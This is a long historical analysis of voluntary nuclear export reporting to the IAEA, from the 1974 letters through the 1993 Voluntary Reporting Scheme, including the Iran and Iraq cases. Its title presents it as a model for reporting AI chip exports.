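# Voluntary Reporting of Nuclear Exports, from the 1974 Letters to the Additional Protocol, and Its Use as a Model for AI Chips

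## Nuclear suppliers, safeguards and the missing export information

In July 1974 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that nuclear material declared as peaceful stays in peaceful use. They promised to report their exports and imports of nuclear material, though no safeguards agreement required it. By 1997 a wider version of the practice, which also covered equipment, had become a legal duty for states that accept a new agreement, the Additional Protocol. Why governments volunteered this information, and whether doing so helped bring about the later duty, are relevant to a newer proposal that states exporting advanced AI chips could start a comparable regime by reporting their own sales.

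### What the IAEA counts

Safeguards are the accounting, reporting and inspection by which the IAEA checks what states declare about their nuclear activities. The IAEA's Statute, in force since July 1957, lets the agency apply safeguards to projects it assists and to other nuclear activities when states ask. Early agreements covered only specific items, such as one reactor and its fuel, so a state could run other plants that the agreements did not cover.

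The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, requires every non-nuclear-weapon state that joins it to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. There are five: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA's Board of Governors, which decides safeguards policy and today has 35 member states, approved the model text for these agreements in April 1971, and the IAEA published it as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

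Nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, because the check is meant to detect a move from peaceful use to weapons and these five already have weapons. All five later signed voluntary offer agreements, under which each state lists civilian material or facilities and the IAEA may choose which to safeguard. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, one motive was to calm fears that safeguards would put other states' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

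"Nuclear material" has a narrow meaning here. It takes in source material, which is natural or depleted uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material, which is plutonium-239, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235. Ore does not count. For everything that does, the IAEA relies mainly on bookkeeping. Each state divides its plants into areas where it can measure what enters, what leaves and what is there. At intervals the operator takes a physical count, and the IAEA compares that count with the books:

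material unaccounted for = (last count + recorded increases − recorded decreases) − new count

Imports count as increases and exports as decreases. A large remainder means that material is missing or the measurements were poor.

This sum does not include equipment, because a reactor pressure vessel, a gas centrifuge or a machine for chopping up spent fuel contains no nuclear material when it crosses a border. It also leaves out two substances that safeguards officials call non-nuclear material: heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, and very pure graphite. Both slow down neutrons, and a reactor that runs on natural uranium generally needs one or the other. A state with a comprehensive agreement had to give the IAEA design information about any plant that would hold nuclear material, but until 1992 the standard deadline was only 180 days before the material went in. In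 principle, a government could spend years importing and assembling the parts of a plant before it had to tell the IAEA about them.

### One shipment, one report

Suppose a nuclear-weapon state ships 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3 per cent to a non-nuclear-weapon state that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

The receiver must notify the IAEA of any import above one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights material roughly by its usefulness for weapons. For plutonium, it is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so the shipment of 20,000 kilograms at 3 per cent counts as 20,000 × 0.03², or 18 effective kilograms. The threshold is equivalent to 1 kilogram of plutonium, about 1.1 tonnes of this fuel, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The notice must arrive by the day the receiver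 takes responsibility for the material, and it gives the expected quantity and composition, the place of delivery and the date of unpacking. IAEA inspectors may attend the unpacking and measure the material, but they may not delay the unpacking.

If the sender had also been a non-nuclear-weapon state, it would have had to notify the IAEA, normally at least two weeks before it prepared the uranium for shipping. The IAEA could then have compared two accounts of the same transfer, a check that its analysts call transit matching. A nuclear-weapon state had no such obligation. Goodman and Stern's *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, a paper by a State Department official and a Brookhaven National Laboratory specialist, describes this as a gap in the information available to the IAEA.

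The gap mattered very little when the receiver reported its imports honestly, but it allowed a dishonest receiver to hide material. Suppose a receiver has 40 tonnes on its books, takes in 20 more, records only 15 of them and puts the other 5 in a store that it never declares. Its books now show 55 tonnes, and inspectors who visit the declared sites count 55 tonnes, so the material unaccounted for is zero. To find the missing 5 tonnes, the IAEA needs a record from somebody else, most obviously the sender.

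Exports from non-nuclear-weapon states were better documented. When such a state sent safeguarded material to a country where it would no longer be under safeguards, the sender had to notify the IAEA and arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer within three months. A non-nuclear-weapon state also had to notify the IAEA when it imported uranium concentrate not yet pure enough for full safeguards, or exported it to another such state, unless the purpose was non-nuclear.

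The gap was wider for equipment. If the ship with the 20 tonnes of uranium had also carried a pressure vessel, neither government would have had to report the vessel as a transfer, even if both had been non-nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA therefore lacked one side of the record for nuclear material shipped out of nuclear-weapon states, and both sides for equipment, heavy water and graphite, whoever the trading partners were.

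### Conditions of supply

Governments placed rules on nuclear exports in the same years, but those rules mostly did not keep the IAEA informed.

The legal basis is Article III.2 of the NPT, which binds every party, including nuclear-weapon states. Each party undertakes not to supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless that material comes under IAEA safeguards. The same condition covers equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material. When a state supplies equipment, the safeguards apply to the nuclear material that passes through it, not to the equipment itself.

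The treaty's negotiators left "especially designed or prepared" undefined, so an exporter that read the phrase narrowly could sell items without safeguards that a stricter competitor would sell only with them. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier and would-be supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a common interpretation. The Zangger Committee (2000) later told an NPT conference that its members had wanted to meet their treaty obligations "on a basis of fair commercial competition". They kept the group informal and agreed that its decisions would not be legally binding. Each government would carry them out through its own export laws.

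On 22 August 1974 ten governments sent the results to the IAEA, which circulated them as *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). One memorandum dealt with nuclear material. The other contained what suppliers came to call the trigger list, because the export of a listed item triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving state. The first list was short. It named:

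- reactors, except very small ones designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, and parts such as pressure vessels, control rods and fuel-loading machines;
- heavy water above 200 kilograms of deuterium, and nuclear-grade graphite above 30 tonnes, for any one country in twelve months;
- plants for reprocessing spent fuel and for making new fuel;
- equipment for separating the isotopes of uranium, in a single line.

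The annex was hardly more specific. For reprocessing, the suppliers identified only two pieces of equipment that qualified, the machine that chops up spent fuel and a type of tank shaped to prevent a chain reaction. The committee has revised the list many times since, most recently in November 2025.

Before selling a listed item to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT, a government that followed the memoranda had to tell the buyer that the nuclear material involved must not go into explosives, and satisfy itself that an IAEA safeguards agreement would cover that material. For a buyer inside the treaty, the only extra step concerned re-export to states outside it, since a comprehensive agreement was supposed to cover the rest. Iraq, whose hidden programme came to light in the early 1990s, was a treaty member. The procedure did not require the seller to tell the IAEA that a sale had taken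 place. Goodman and Stern note that the exporter should obtain assurances from the importer, but that "there is no requirement to communicate with the IAEA".

The August letters are easy to confuse with the July letters because three governments signed both sets and the IAEA published both as information circulars within about six weeks. In the July letters (INFCIRC/207), the three governments promised to provide information about actual shipments of nuclear material. In the August letters (INFCIRC/209), the ten governments announced the terms on which they would sell, but did not mention reporting individual sales.

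Zangger Committee members reported their sales to one another. According to the committee's own history, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), they agreed to exchange annual returns on exports, or on export licences, to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. The returns circulate in confidence among members each April. Some suppliers were therefore already compiling a record of sensitive exports in the 1970s. The returns did not go to the IAEA, which had inspectors and the receiving states' declarations to check them against.

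The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of meetings in London in 1975, after India's nuclear test the previous year. Seven governments attended at first: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The group was meant partly to include important exporters, such as France, that had not joined the NPT, the treaty that the Zangger Committee's understandings interpreted. The group's guidelines, which the IAEA published in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254, went beyond the treaty's minimum and came with a slightly longer trigger list. The group then did little until 1991. In 1992 its members agreed to sell trigger-list items only to non-nuclear-weapon states that have safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and they wrote a second set of guidelines for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

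These guidelines also set conditions of supply. A supplier should authorise a transfer only when the buyer's government has given formal assurances about use, safeguards and resale. The guidelines have no legal force of their own, and each government, rather than the group, decides whether to license an export. Members do share information with one another, including notices of dual-use sales they have refused, so that no other member approves the same sale without first consulting the one that refused it.

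### Controlling an export and reporting it

An export control applies before the goods leave. A company applies for a licence, and officials check the item against a list, seek assurances from the buyer's government, and grant or refuse the licence. The exporting government keeps the file. An export report goes to an outside body and records what was shipped, where, and in what quantity. The report does not itself stop a shipment, but it is useful when compared with other information, such as the receiver's declaration or what inspectors find on site.

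A government can control nuclear exports and report them to the IAEA, or do either without the other. It may license a reactor vessel under strict conditions without reporting it, or report a shipment of uranium that nobody had any reason to restrict. Control also depends on the exporter's judgement of the buyer at the time of sale. If that judgement turns out to be wrong, a report of the sale can still be useful years later.

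A government can report only the exports it knows about, so reporting depends on some form of export control. Hans Blix, then Director General of the IAEA, noted in 1997 that the Additional Protocol would oblige states to have such a mechanism, if only to learn what was entering or leaving the country. The suppliers who wrote trigger lists and licensing rules in the 1970s had therefore built much of what reporting would need, including an agreed description of the goods, but they had not agreed to send the resulting export information to the IAEA.

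Confidentiality was a limited obstacle to reporting exports to the IAEA. Under the model agreement of 1971, the IAEA must protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may not pass what it learns through safeguards to any other state, though it may give its Board specific information that the Board needs. A supplier that reports to the IAEA on such terms discloses less to its competitors than one that sends them annual returns.

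### The sequence from 1974 to 1997

Reporting to the IAEA grew in five steps, the first three for nuclear material and the last two for equipment as well.

- 1974: The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, the only nuclear-weapon states then in the NPT, promise information on their exports and imports of nuclear material. Their letters are dated 10 July.
- 1984: France makes a similar commitment in a letter of 7 February.
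- 1991: China follows on 15 November.
- 1993: In February the Board of Governors endorses the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, which is open to all states and adds specified equipment and non-nuclear material.
- 1997: On 15 May the Board approves the Model Additional Protocol. Non-nuclear-weapon states that bring such a protocol into force must report their exports of the equipment and non-nuclear material listed in its Annex II.

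## The 1974 letters on nuclear material

Later in July 1974 the IAEA published the first three letters, from the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, as INFCIRC/207, *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material*. The three states wrote that they wanted to assist the agency's safeguards work. France followed in 1984 and China in 1991, before both joined the NPT in 1992. The letters gave the IAEA exporters' reports of many shipments that previously only the receiving state had reported. They did not cover small shipments, such as Iran's undeclared uranium import in 1991.

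### What the governments promised

The later letters give the terms most fully. France's, which the IAEA published as *Notification à l'Agence d'exportations et d'importations de matières nucléaires* (1984), and China's, in an addendum of the same title (1991), match clause for clause. Goodman and Stern describe them as similar to the 1974 commitments, and American regulations use the same quantity threshold, so the 1974 letters very probably contained the same details.

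France and China promised to notify the IAEA of any planned export of nuclear material that was for peaceful purposes, was going to a non-nuclear-weapon state and exceeded one effective kilogram. The notice would give:

- the organisation or company preparing the material for export;
- a description of the material and, if possible, its expected composition and quantity;
- the state and the organisation or company due to receive it, and also the final destination if a second country was to process the material before passing it to a third.

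The IAEA would normally receive this notice at least ten days before the export. The government would confirm the date and the actual quantity and composition promptly after the shipment. The confirmation matters more than the notice for later checks because it records what was shipped rather than a plan that could change.

A non-nuclear-weapon state that sends material abroad also gives the IAEA advance notice. Where necessary, the agency then sends inspectors to check the material before it leaves and seal the containers, so that anyone who opens one on the way leaves a trace. Joseph Nardi, who headed the agency's section for data-processing services, described this practice in *International Transfers of Nuclear Material* (1986), an article in the IAEA's bulletin. The French and Chinese letters offered only information and gave inspectors no right to see the material before it left, although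 inspectors could still check it at its destination.

The promise on imports was narrower. It covered only material that had been under IAEA safeguards in the exporting state immediately before export, again above one effective kilogram. The importing government would give no advance notice, but would report the material's description, composition and quantity, and the state and organisation that had sent it, as soon as possible after it arrived.

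Import reports guard against a different deception than export reports do, in which a state overstates its exports. Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state has 40 tonnes of uranium on its books and declares that it has sent 10 tonnes to a nuclear-weapon state, but sends only 8 and hides the other 2. Its books now show 30 tonnes, inspectors count 30 tonnes at the declared sites, and nothing seems to be missing. A report from the importer that 8 tonnes arrived would expose the difference.

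The promises left out much nuclear trade, including exports from one nuclear-weapon state to another, exports for military purposes, and source material for non-nuclear uses, such as depleted uranium for ballast. They also left out equipment, heavy water and graphite. But they applied to exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state, including those outside the NPT. Regulations of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treat every foreign country as a non-nuclear-weapon state except China, France, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. Exports to India therefore still called for a report, even though it had exploded a nuclear device in May 1974.

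### The threshold

In effective kilograms, plutonium counts at its full weight and enriched uranium at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment. For other material, the model safeguards agreement of 1971 sets fixed multipliers of 0.0001 for uranium with an enrichment between 0.5 and 1 per cent, which includes natural uranium, and 0.00005 for thorium and for uranium at or below 0.5 per cent. The weight is that of the uranium, plutonium or thorium alone, excluding other elements in a compound.

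| Material | Factor | Amount equal to one effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90 per cent | 0.81 | 1.2 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent | 0.04 | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 3 per cent | 0.0009 | 1.1 tonnes |
| Natural uranium | 0.0001 | 10 tonnes |
| Thorium, or uranium at or below 0.5 per cent | 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |

A threshold this large limits reports to shipments that could contribute fairly directly to a weapon. It also lets a government export up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium without telling the IAEA.

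The French and Chinese letters applied the threshold to each export and did not mention repeated small ones. American practice is stricter. The NRC rule *Circumstances requiring advance notification* requires companies to give notice of any export above one effective kilogram that is going directly or indirectly to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The NRC adds together shipments if a company expects to make two or more to the same country within 90 days. An exporter that sent 6 tonnes of natural uranium in March and 6 more in April would have to give notice of both, but would not have to report either under the wording of the French and Chinese letters.

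### Matching the two reports

According to Nardi, the nuclear-weapon states recognised that they were the sender or receiver in most international transfers of nuclear material. Without their reports, transit matching could not have worked for most of those transfers.

In the earlier example, a nuclear-weapon state ships 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3 per cent, well above the threshold. The sender tells the IAEA to expect about 20 tonnes at a named fuel plant. The receiver also sends advance notice. After the ship leaves, the sender confirms the actual weight and date. The uranium is now what Nardi calls material in transit, meaning that it has left one measuring area but not yet entered another. When it arrives, the fuel plant's operator enters it in the books, and the receiving government sends the IAEA an inventory change report, the form on which a state records each increase or decrease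 in its nuclear material.

The IAEA's software then tries to match the sender's entry with the receiver's. This is easiest when both give the same batch name and weight. Because two sets of scales seldom agree exactly, *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) advises the receiver to report the sender's figures first and submit any correction afterwards. The paper came out of a February 2016 meeting at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with officials from the United States, Canada, Japan, the IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority.

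In 2016 the IAEA was receiving reports of about 900,000 transactions a year from all reporting states, not just the five that wrote letters. About 500,000 of these transactions were transfers within or between countries. The software could pair about 95 per cent of the domestic transfers on its own, but only about 25 per cent of the foreign ones.

A transfer that the software cannot pair is not necessarily suspicious. IAEA staff try to match it by hand and, if they fail, list it in either a quarterly message about imports or a half-yearly statement to the government concerned. The government's safeguards office then asks the plant operator what happened. Gilligan and colleagues gave the officials at Oak Ridge practice cases about an imaginary country called Neptune, including two that a corrected report would settle. In one, the code Neptune had reported for the foreign plant receiving an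 export belonged to a facility that had already closed. In the other, Neptune had reported an export two weeks before learning that the ship had broken down and returned with the cargo still on board.

During routine visits, inspectors also check that shipping documents agree with the plant's records, and that those records agree with what the state has told the IAEA. Even so, some transfers stay unmatched for months or years, and Gilligan and colleagues mention decades. They attribute the delays mainly to inaccurate reports rather than late ones.

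If the sender reports an export to the IAEA and the receiver reports nothing, the IAEA has reason to ask whether the receiver has hidden an import. The same is true if the sender reports 20 tonnes and the receiver 15. The comparison cannot show which side is wrong, and the mismatch may have an innocent explanation, but the IAEA has a date, a quantity and a named consignee to ask about.

A receiver's report with no matching report from the sender seems less serious, since the receiver has declared the material and inspectors can count it. But a state that had secretly produced uranium might record it as an import to explain where it came from. A report from a nuclear-weapon state may also be missing for ordinary reasons. The shipment may have been below the threshold, or the sender may not have reported it. Gilligan and colleagues attribute a number of unmatched transfers to differences in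 how nuclear-weapon states apply INFCIRC/207, with one reporting a shipment and the other not. These states may also leave out details that a comprehensive safeguards agreement would require, in which case the software cannot match the reports.

If neither side reports, the IAEA has nothing to compare. That was the position after Iran's import in 1991.

### Iran's undeclared uranium

That year, Iran received about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds and did not tell the IAEA. The shipment contained 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, and 400 kilograms of uranium dioxide. Iran stored the material at an undeclared laboratory in Tehran. The IAEA described the case to its Board of Governors in June 2003, in *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). It referred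 to the seller only as "the supplier State", but outside analysts generally identify it as China.

The IAEA asked the supplier about the transfers repeatedly before the supplier confirmed them. The agency then raised the import with Iran during the Director General's visit in February 2003, and Iran acknowledged it. The British government told the Board, in *IAEA Board of Governors, 16-20 June 2003* (2003), that the agency could pursue its enquiries only once the supplier had confirmed the delivery. The IAEA did not explain in its report why it had first asked the supplier. Transit matching cannot have been the reason, because Iran had filed no report and the supplier took years to confirm the sale.

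Iran argued that it had not needed to report the import because the total was below one effective kilogram. The arithmetic was correct. By weight, uranium makes up about 68 per cent of the hexafluoride, 76 per cent of the tetrafluoride and 88 per cent of the dioxide:

(1,000 × 0.676) + (400 × 0.758) + (400 × 0.881) ≈ 1,330 kg of uranium

1,330 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.13 effective kilograms

The IAEA gives the same figure of 0.13. But Iran had misread, or claimed to have misread, its safeguards agreement. The threshold of one effective kilogram determines only whether a state must notify the IAEA before an import. All three compounds were pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, and a state must report every change in its stock of such material, whatever the amount. Iran should also have sent the IAEA design information about the laboratory before moving the uranium into it.

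When a nuclear-weapon state sold less than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, the receiver still had to report the transfer, but the seller had made no commitment to do so. A receiver could therefore hide a small import without any risk that a routine report from the seller would reveal it.

China's letter would not have covered this sale, because it would have taken eight such shipments combined to pass the threshold. The delivery was probably also too early. It took place in 1991, before China wrote on 15 November of that year that it meant to start reporting as soon as possible.

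Though the quantity was small, the IAEA considered the 0.13 effective kilograms "not insignificant in terms of a State's ability to conduct nuclear research". Iran said it had converted most of the tetrafluoride into uranium metal in 2000, though none of its existing or planned reactors needed metal for fuel. It had used some of the dioxide to test methods of purifying and converting uranium, and had irradiated small amounts in a research reactor. It said it had not processed the hexafluoride. Inspectors found that one of the small cylinders was lighter than Iran had declared, and Iran attributed the loss of 1.9 kilograms to leaking valves. IAEA inspectors were still examining the cylinders that September.

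The threshold is based on how much a shipment could contribute to a bomb, but a government can learn to process uranium with far less. If the threshold for natural uranium had been lower and a promise to report had already been in effect, the supplier would have sent the IAEA the quantity, the composition and the name of the Iranian recipient at about the time of delivery. The IAEA could then have asked Iran about the uranium while it was still in its containers, before any of the experiments. Instead, the supplier's records established the facts some twelve years later, and only after repeated requests.

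### The Zangger Committee's private returns

The annual returns that Zangger Committee members exchange would not have exposed the sale either, because they cover only exports to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT, and Iran was a party to the treaty.

Under the letters, the IAEA was to receive information about individual shipments within days. The committee's returns come once a year, and those that list export licences do not prove that anything was shipped, since a buyer may cancel the order. However, the committee's history in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* suggests that the returns cover equipment as well as nuclear material, while the letters covered only material.

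Both arrangements could apply to a sale of uranium to India. A supplier in the committee would report the sale to the other members in its April return. If the supplier was also one of the nuclear-weapon states that had written to the IAEA, it would notify the agency before and after a shipment above the threshold. The other members could use the return to see whether a competitor was following the common rules. They had no reports from buyers to compare it with, so they could not use the returns to discover that a buyer had concealed an import.

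### Whether the promises became binding

Goodman and Stern write that all five nuclear-weapon states later made these commitments legally binding through their voluntary offer agreements. The dates do not fit this claim for two of the five states.

| State | Letter to the IAEA | Voluntary offer agreement enters into force |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | July 1974 | 1978 |
| United States | July 1974 | 1980 |
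| Soviet Union | July 1974 | 1985 |
| France | February 1984 | 1981 |
| China | November 1991 | 1989 |

The French and Chinese agreements had each been in force for more than two years when the two governments wrote their letters, so neither agreement can have made the promises in those letters binding. It is also hard to see why either government would have written if its agreement already required it to report the same exports and imports.

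For the other three, the order of events at least allows what Goodman and Stern describe. The evidence is strongest for the United States. The NRC rule on export notices is one of the regulations that apply the American safeguards agreement to companies, and NRC (2007) defines "Agreement" in those regulations as the one between the United States and the IAEA. American exporters must therefore give notice. This duty to the NRC does not settle whether the United States owes the information to the IAEA, because a government can require its companies to report in order to keep a voluntary promise.

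Accounts of how the system worked in practice suggest that the safeguards agreements did not make the whole promise binding. When Nardi wrote in 1986, the British, American and Soviet agreements were all in force, and he still treated the promise in INFCIRC/207 as separate from them. The agreements, he explained, placed an agreed number of civilian facilities under safeguards, and those facilities had to report in the same way as facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states. A selected plant would therefore have to include its exports in its accounts, but the reporting of exports from a plant that the IAEA had not selected would still depend on the letters. Goodman and Stern's claim may therefore be true for the selected plants only.

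Later descriptions also call the reports voluntary. *Transit Matching for International Safeguards*, a 2014 conference abstract, says that states with comprehensive agreements must declare their transfers, while nuclear-weapon states do so voluntarily under INFCIRC/207. Gilligan and colleagues describe this the same way two years later, and an American official who worked on nuclear material reports took part in their meeting.

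The letters may have been binding in themselves. A public declaration can bind a state under international law if the state intends it to, as the International Court of Justice held in December 1974 in cases about French nuclear tests. But the French and Chinese letters do not clearly show that intention. Each government said that it had "decided" to provide the information on a continuing basis, that it intended to begin soon, and that the IAEA could discuss the details with its representatives. Neither letter mentions withdrawal or any consequence for failing to report.

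If part of the French promise did later become an obligation, it would have to be through a newer agreement, such as France's Additional Protocol (*Protocole additionnel à l'Accord*), in force since 30 April 2004. The British protocol, in the text that the UK government (2024) published, is an example of how far such a duty can go. It requires the United Kingdom to report exports of uranium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment when more than ten tonnes go to one non-nuclear-weapon state. Successive smaller exports to the same state count toward the ten tonnes, which closes the loophole in the French and Chinese letters, but only for this less refined material. The three compounds that Iran bought were all past that stage.

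Gilligan and colleagues suggested in 2016 that governments revise the thresholds in INFCIRC/207 and write more specific guidelines for the reports. They added that governments making any revision should take care to keep the nuclear-weapon states reporting voluntarily.

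## The Voluntary Reporting Scheme of 1993

The letters from the nuclear-weapon states did not cover equipment for processing nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found a weapons programme that relied heavily on imported equipment of this kind. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors endorsed the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, under which any member state could report its exports of nuclear equipment as well as its trade in nuclear material. The agency's staff had asked for much more, but governments objected to most of the proposed work for importing states. Few governments then sent the reports that remained in the scheme.

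### What Iraq had bought abroad

Under its comprehensive safeguards agreement, Iraq had declared three facilities at its Tuwaitha research centre: two research reactors and a laboratory for making fuel. After the war, the UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors much wider rights than the safeguards agreement did. They found that Iraq had done secret nuclear work in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at large plants elsewhere. Two of these plants were for electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to pull apart the isotopes of uranium. Another was for gas centrifuges, and a fourth, at Al Jesira, converted uranium concentrate into the compounds that enrichment requires.

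Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history that the US Department of Energy paid for, list some of what Iraq had imported for this programme:

- designs and equipment for the conversion plant at Al Jesira;
- specialised high-voltage power supplies for electromagnetic separation;
- gas centrifuge assemblies, centrifuge parts and supporting equipment.

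The exporting states had not reported these goods to the IAEA, and no rule required them to. Since Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, a supplier could presume that Iraq would use the equipment in a declared plant.

A supplier's report would have given the IAEA reason to doubt that presumption. None of Iraq's three declared facilities had any use for a centrifuge, so the agency could have asked where the parts had gone. Such reports would still have missed dual-use goods, which were not on the trigger lists. Iraq bought those too, according to Goodman and Stern.

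In the year before the war, some governments were tracking and intercepting goods meant for Iraq's centrifuge programme, but they did not give the IAEA their evidence. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the evidence would not have pointed to a particular site. Inspectors normally had access only to agreed points inside declared facilities. To go anywhere else they needed a special inspection, and the Director General was expected to have a compelling case before requesting one. An export report that named a buyer but no location would have been hard to act on for the same reason.

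Export reports would not have revealed the uranium that Iraq used at Al Jesira, because it came from Iraq. Iraq had properly declared the concentrate it imported from Niger and Portugal. It had also produced more than 100 tons at its own plant at Al Qaim, but it did not have to tell the IAEA about this material because it was not yet pure enough for full safeguards. To detect such material, the IAEA needed information about production as well as trade.

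### The January 1992 proposal

The Secretariat, the IAEA's staff under its Director General, drafted a plan that covered both. It went to the Board in January 1992 as Board paper GOV/2568.

States with comprehensive safeguards agreements would report all imports and exports of nuclear material above a small quantity, including concentrate and material for non-nuclear uses, which the existing rules partly exempted. They would also report how much concentrate they produced and their stocks of concentrate and other partly refined material at each location. Inspectors would be able to check all of this information.

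For equipment and non-nuclear material such as heavy water, the Secretariat wanted a system much like the one for uranium. States with comprehensive agreements would report their exports and imports of listed items, and all other states would report what they sold to those states or bought from them. The IAEA would match the two reports of each transfer and consider whether the goods suited the buyer's declared nuclear programme. Inspectors would confirm that an item had arrived at a declared facility, and that the operator had installed it and was still using it as declared. States with comprehensive agreements would also report the listed equipment they made or already owned, again by location.

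In the earlier example, a reactor pressure vessel travelled with the 20 tonnes of uranium. Under this plan, the seller and the buyer would both have reported the vessel, and an inspector would have gone to see it in the reactor.

Published accounts differ on whether the Secretariat meant the reports to be compulsory. Goodman and Stern call GOV/2568 a proposal for "mandatory reporting and verification". According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Secretariat asked states to provide the information voluntarily, but recognised that it would need new legal authority and asked the Board to request a protocol, an addition to the safeguards agreements. These accounts are compatible if "mandatory" describes the Secretariat's eventual goal. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the paper in much more detail, so their account is probably the better guide to what the Secretariat first asked of states. However,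 they mention the protocol at the end of their account of the equipment proposals, so it is less clear that the same plan applied to nuclear material.

The Board could not have made the reports compulsory by a vote. Pakistan reminded it in February 1992 that states enter safeguards agreements voluntarily and that each state would have to agree to any change. But the Secretariat was already considering a binding agreement before any state had volunteered a report on equipment.

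### Objections from the Board

The Secretariat presented the plan informally to Board members on 5 February 1992. Hans Blix, the Director General, then wrote to the Board's chairman to ask that all states report, including nuclear-weapon states, and that the Board decide what states would report before it took up verification.

Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Egypt, Germany, Hungary, Japan and Norway supported the first request when the Board met later that month, and the United Kingdom and the United States accepted it. A rule that applied only to states with comprehensive agreements would have added to the burden on their industries but not on competitors in the nuclear-weapon states.

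Most governments that spoke about verification opposed it. Canada welcomed what it called Blix's decision "to abandon" the proposals, although he had only asked to postpone them. It thought the checks would be expensive and was not convinced they would work. The United States, Russia and China also doubted that the checks would achieve much for the money. The United Kingdom was sceptical about more checks on nuclear material but did not rule out occasional ones. France, the main exception, wanted inspectors to look at imported equipment during their routine visits, though not to check every item.

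Governments were more willing to report trade in nuclear material, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to do so. France also supported reports on production, and argued that events in Iraq might have been avoided if the IAEA had known about production, stocks and transfers of uranium concentrate. The other European Community states also supported reports on production, under a joint decision, but Canada was reluctant to provide them.

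Agreeing on reporting for equipment was more difficult. The European Community states had announced the year before that they supported universal reporting of exports and imports. Russia said that wider reporting, including on equipment, would "unquestionably facilitate" the detection of undeclared activities. The United States supported reports on transfers of equipment, but reports on its production had little support.

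Japan opposed the equipment proposals altogether, even though it wanted all states to take part in reporting. It said the proposals went beyond the model safeguards agreement of 1971 and would require significant changes to national laws. China thought it was too early to decide, since the Board had not yet seen which items the list would contain. India said governments would have trouble getting the information from commercial manufacturers.

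Speaking for the Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, Nigeria resisted measures that might conflict with national laws and asked for more detail on what states would have to provide. Rosenthal and colleagues add that these countries had little direct interest in stronger safeguards and feared that the cost would reduce the technical assistance they received from the IAEA. India was cautious for a different reason: it was outside the NPT, had safeguards only on specific facilities and, like Pakistan, did not want new measures to extend to it.

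The United States suggested basing the equipment list on the one that the Zangger Committee or the Nuclear Suppliers Group already used. Mexico rejected this as "tantamount to endorsing the guidelines of a small group of countries". It complained that the guidelines took no account of the countries that bought the equipment or might want to buy it. Belgium had reservations about including dual-use goods, because maintaining such a long list would take a high level of technical expertise.

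Switzerland proposed saving money by relying more on regional systems such as Euratom. Blix answered complaints about cost by asking how much governments were prepared to pay to be confident that a state was keeping its non-proliferation promise.

### How the proposal shrank

The Secretariat revised the plan twice. On 18 May 1992 it issued separate papers on nuclear material (GOV/2588) and on equipment and non-nuclear material (GOV/2589). On 22 January 1993 it combined them in GOV/2629.

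| | GOV/2568, January 1992 | GOV/2588 and GOV/2589, May 1992 | GOV/2629, January 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports and imports of nuclear material | Included | Included | Included |
| Production of nuclear material | Concentrate, by location | Dropped | Described as relevant, but not among the recommended reports |
| Stocks of nuclear material | Concentrate and partly refined material, by location | Included, with nuclear-weapon states also asked to report civilian stocks | Not among the recommended reports |
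| Exports of equipment | Included | Included | Included |
| Imports of equipment | Included | Included | Described as relevant, but not among the recommended reports |
| Production and stocks of equipment | Included, by location | Dropped | Dropped |
| Verification | Routine checks on material and equipment | Only to clear up inconsistencies, and only in states with comprehensive agreements | Follow-up on inconsistencies, with no new rights of access |
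| Equipment list | The IAEA to draw up its own | Based on the two supplier groups' lists, with additions | The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list |

In May the Secretariat used the supplier groups' lists but referred to the groups only as "certain Member States" and "another group of States", because it knew how the Group of 77 felt about them. It also added to the list equipment for four enrichment methods, including electromagnetic separation, which Iraq had used.

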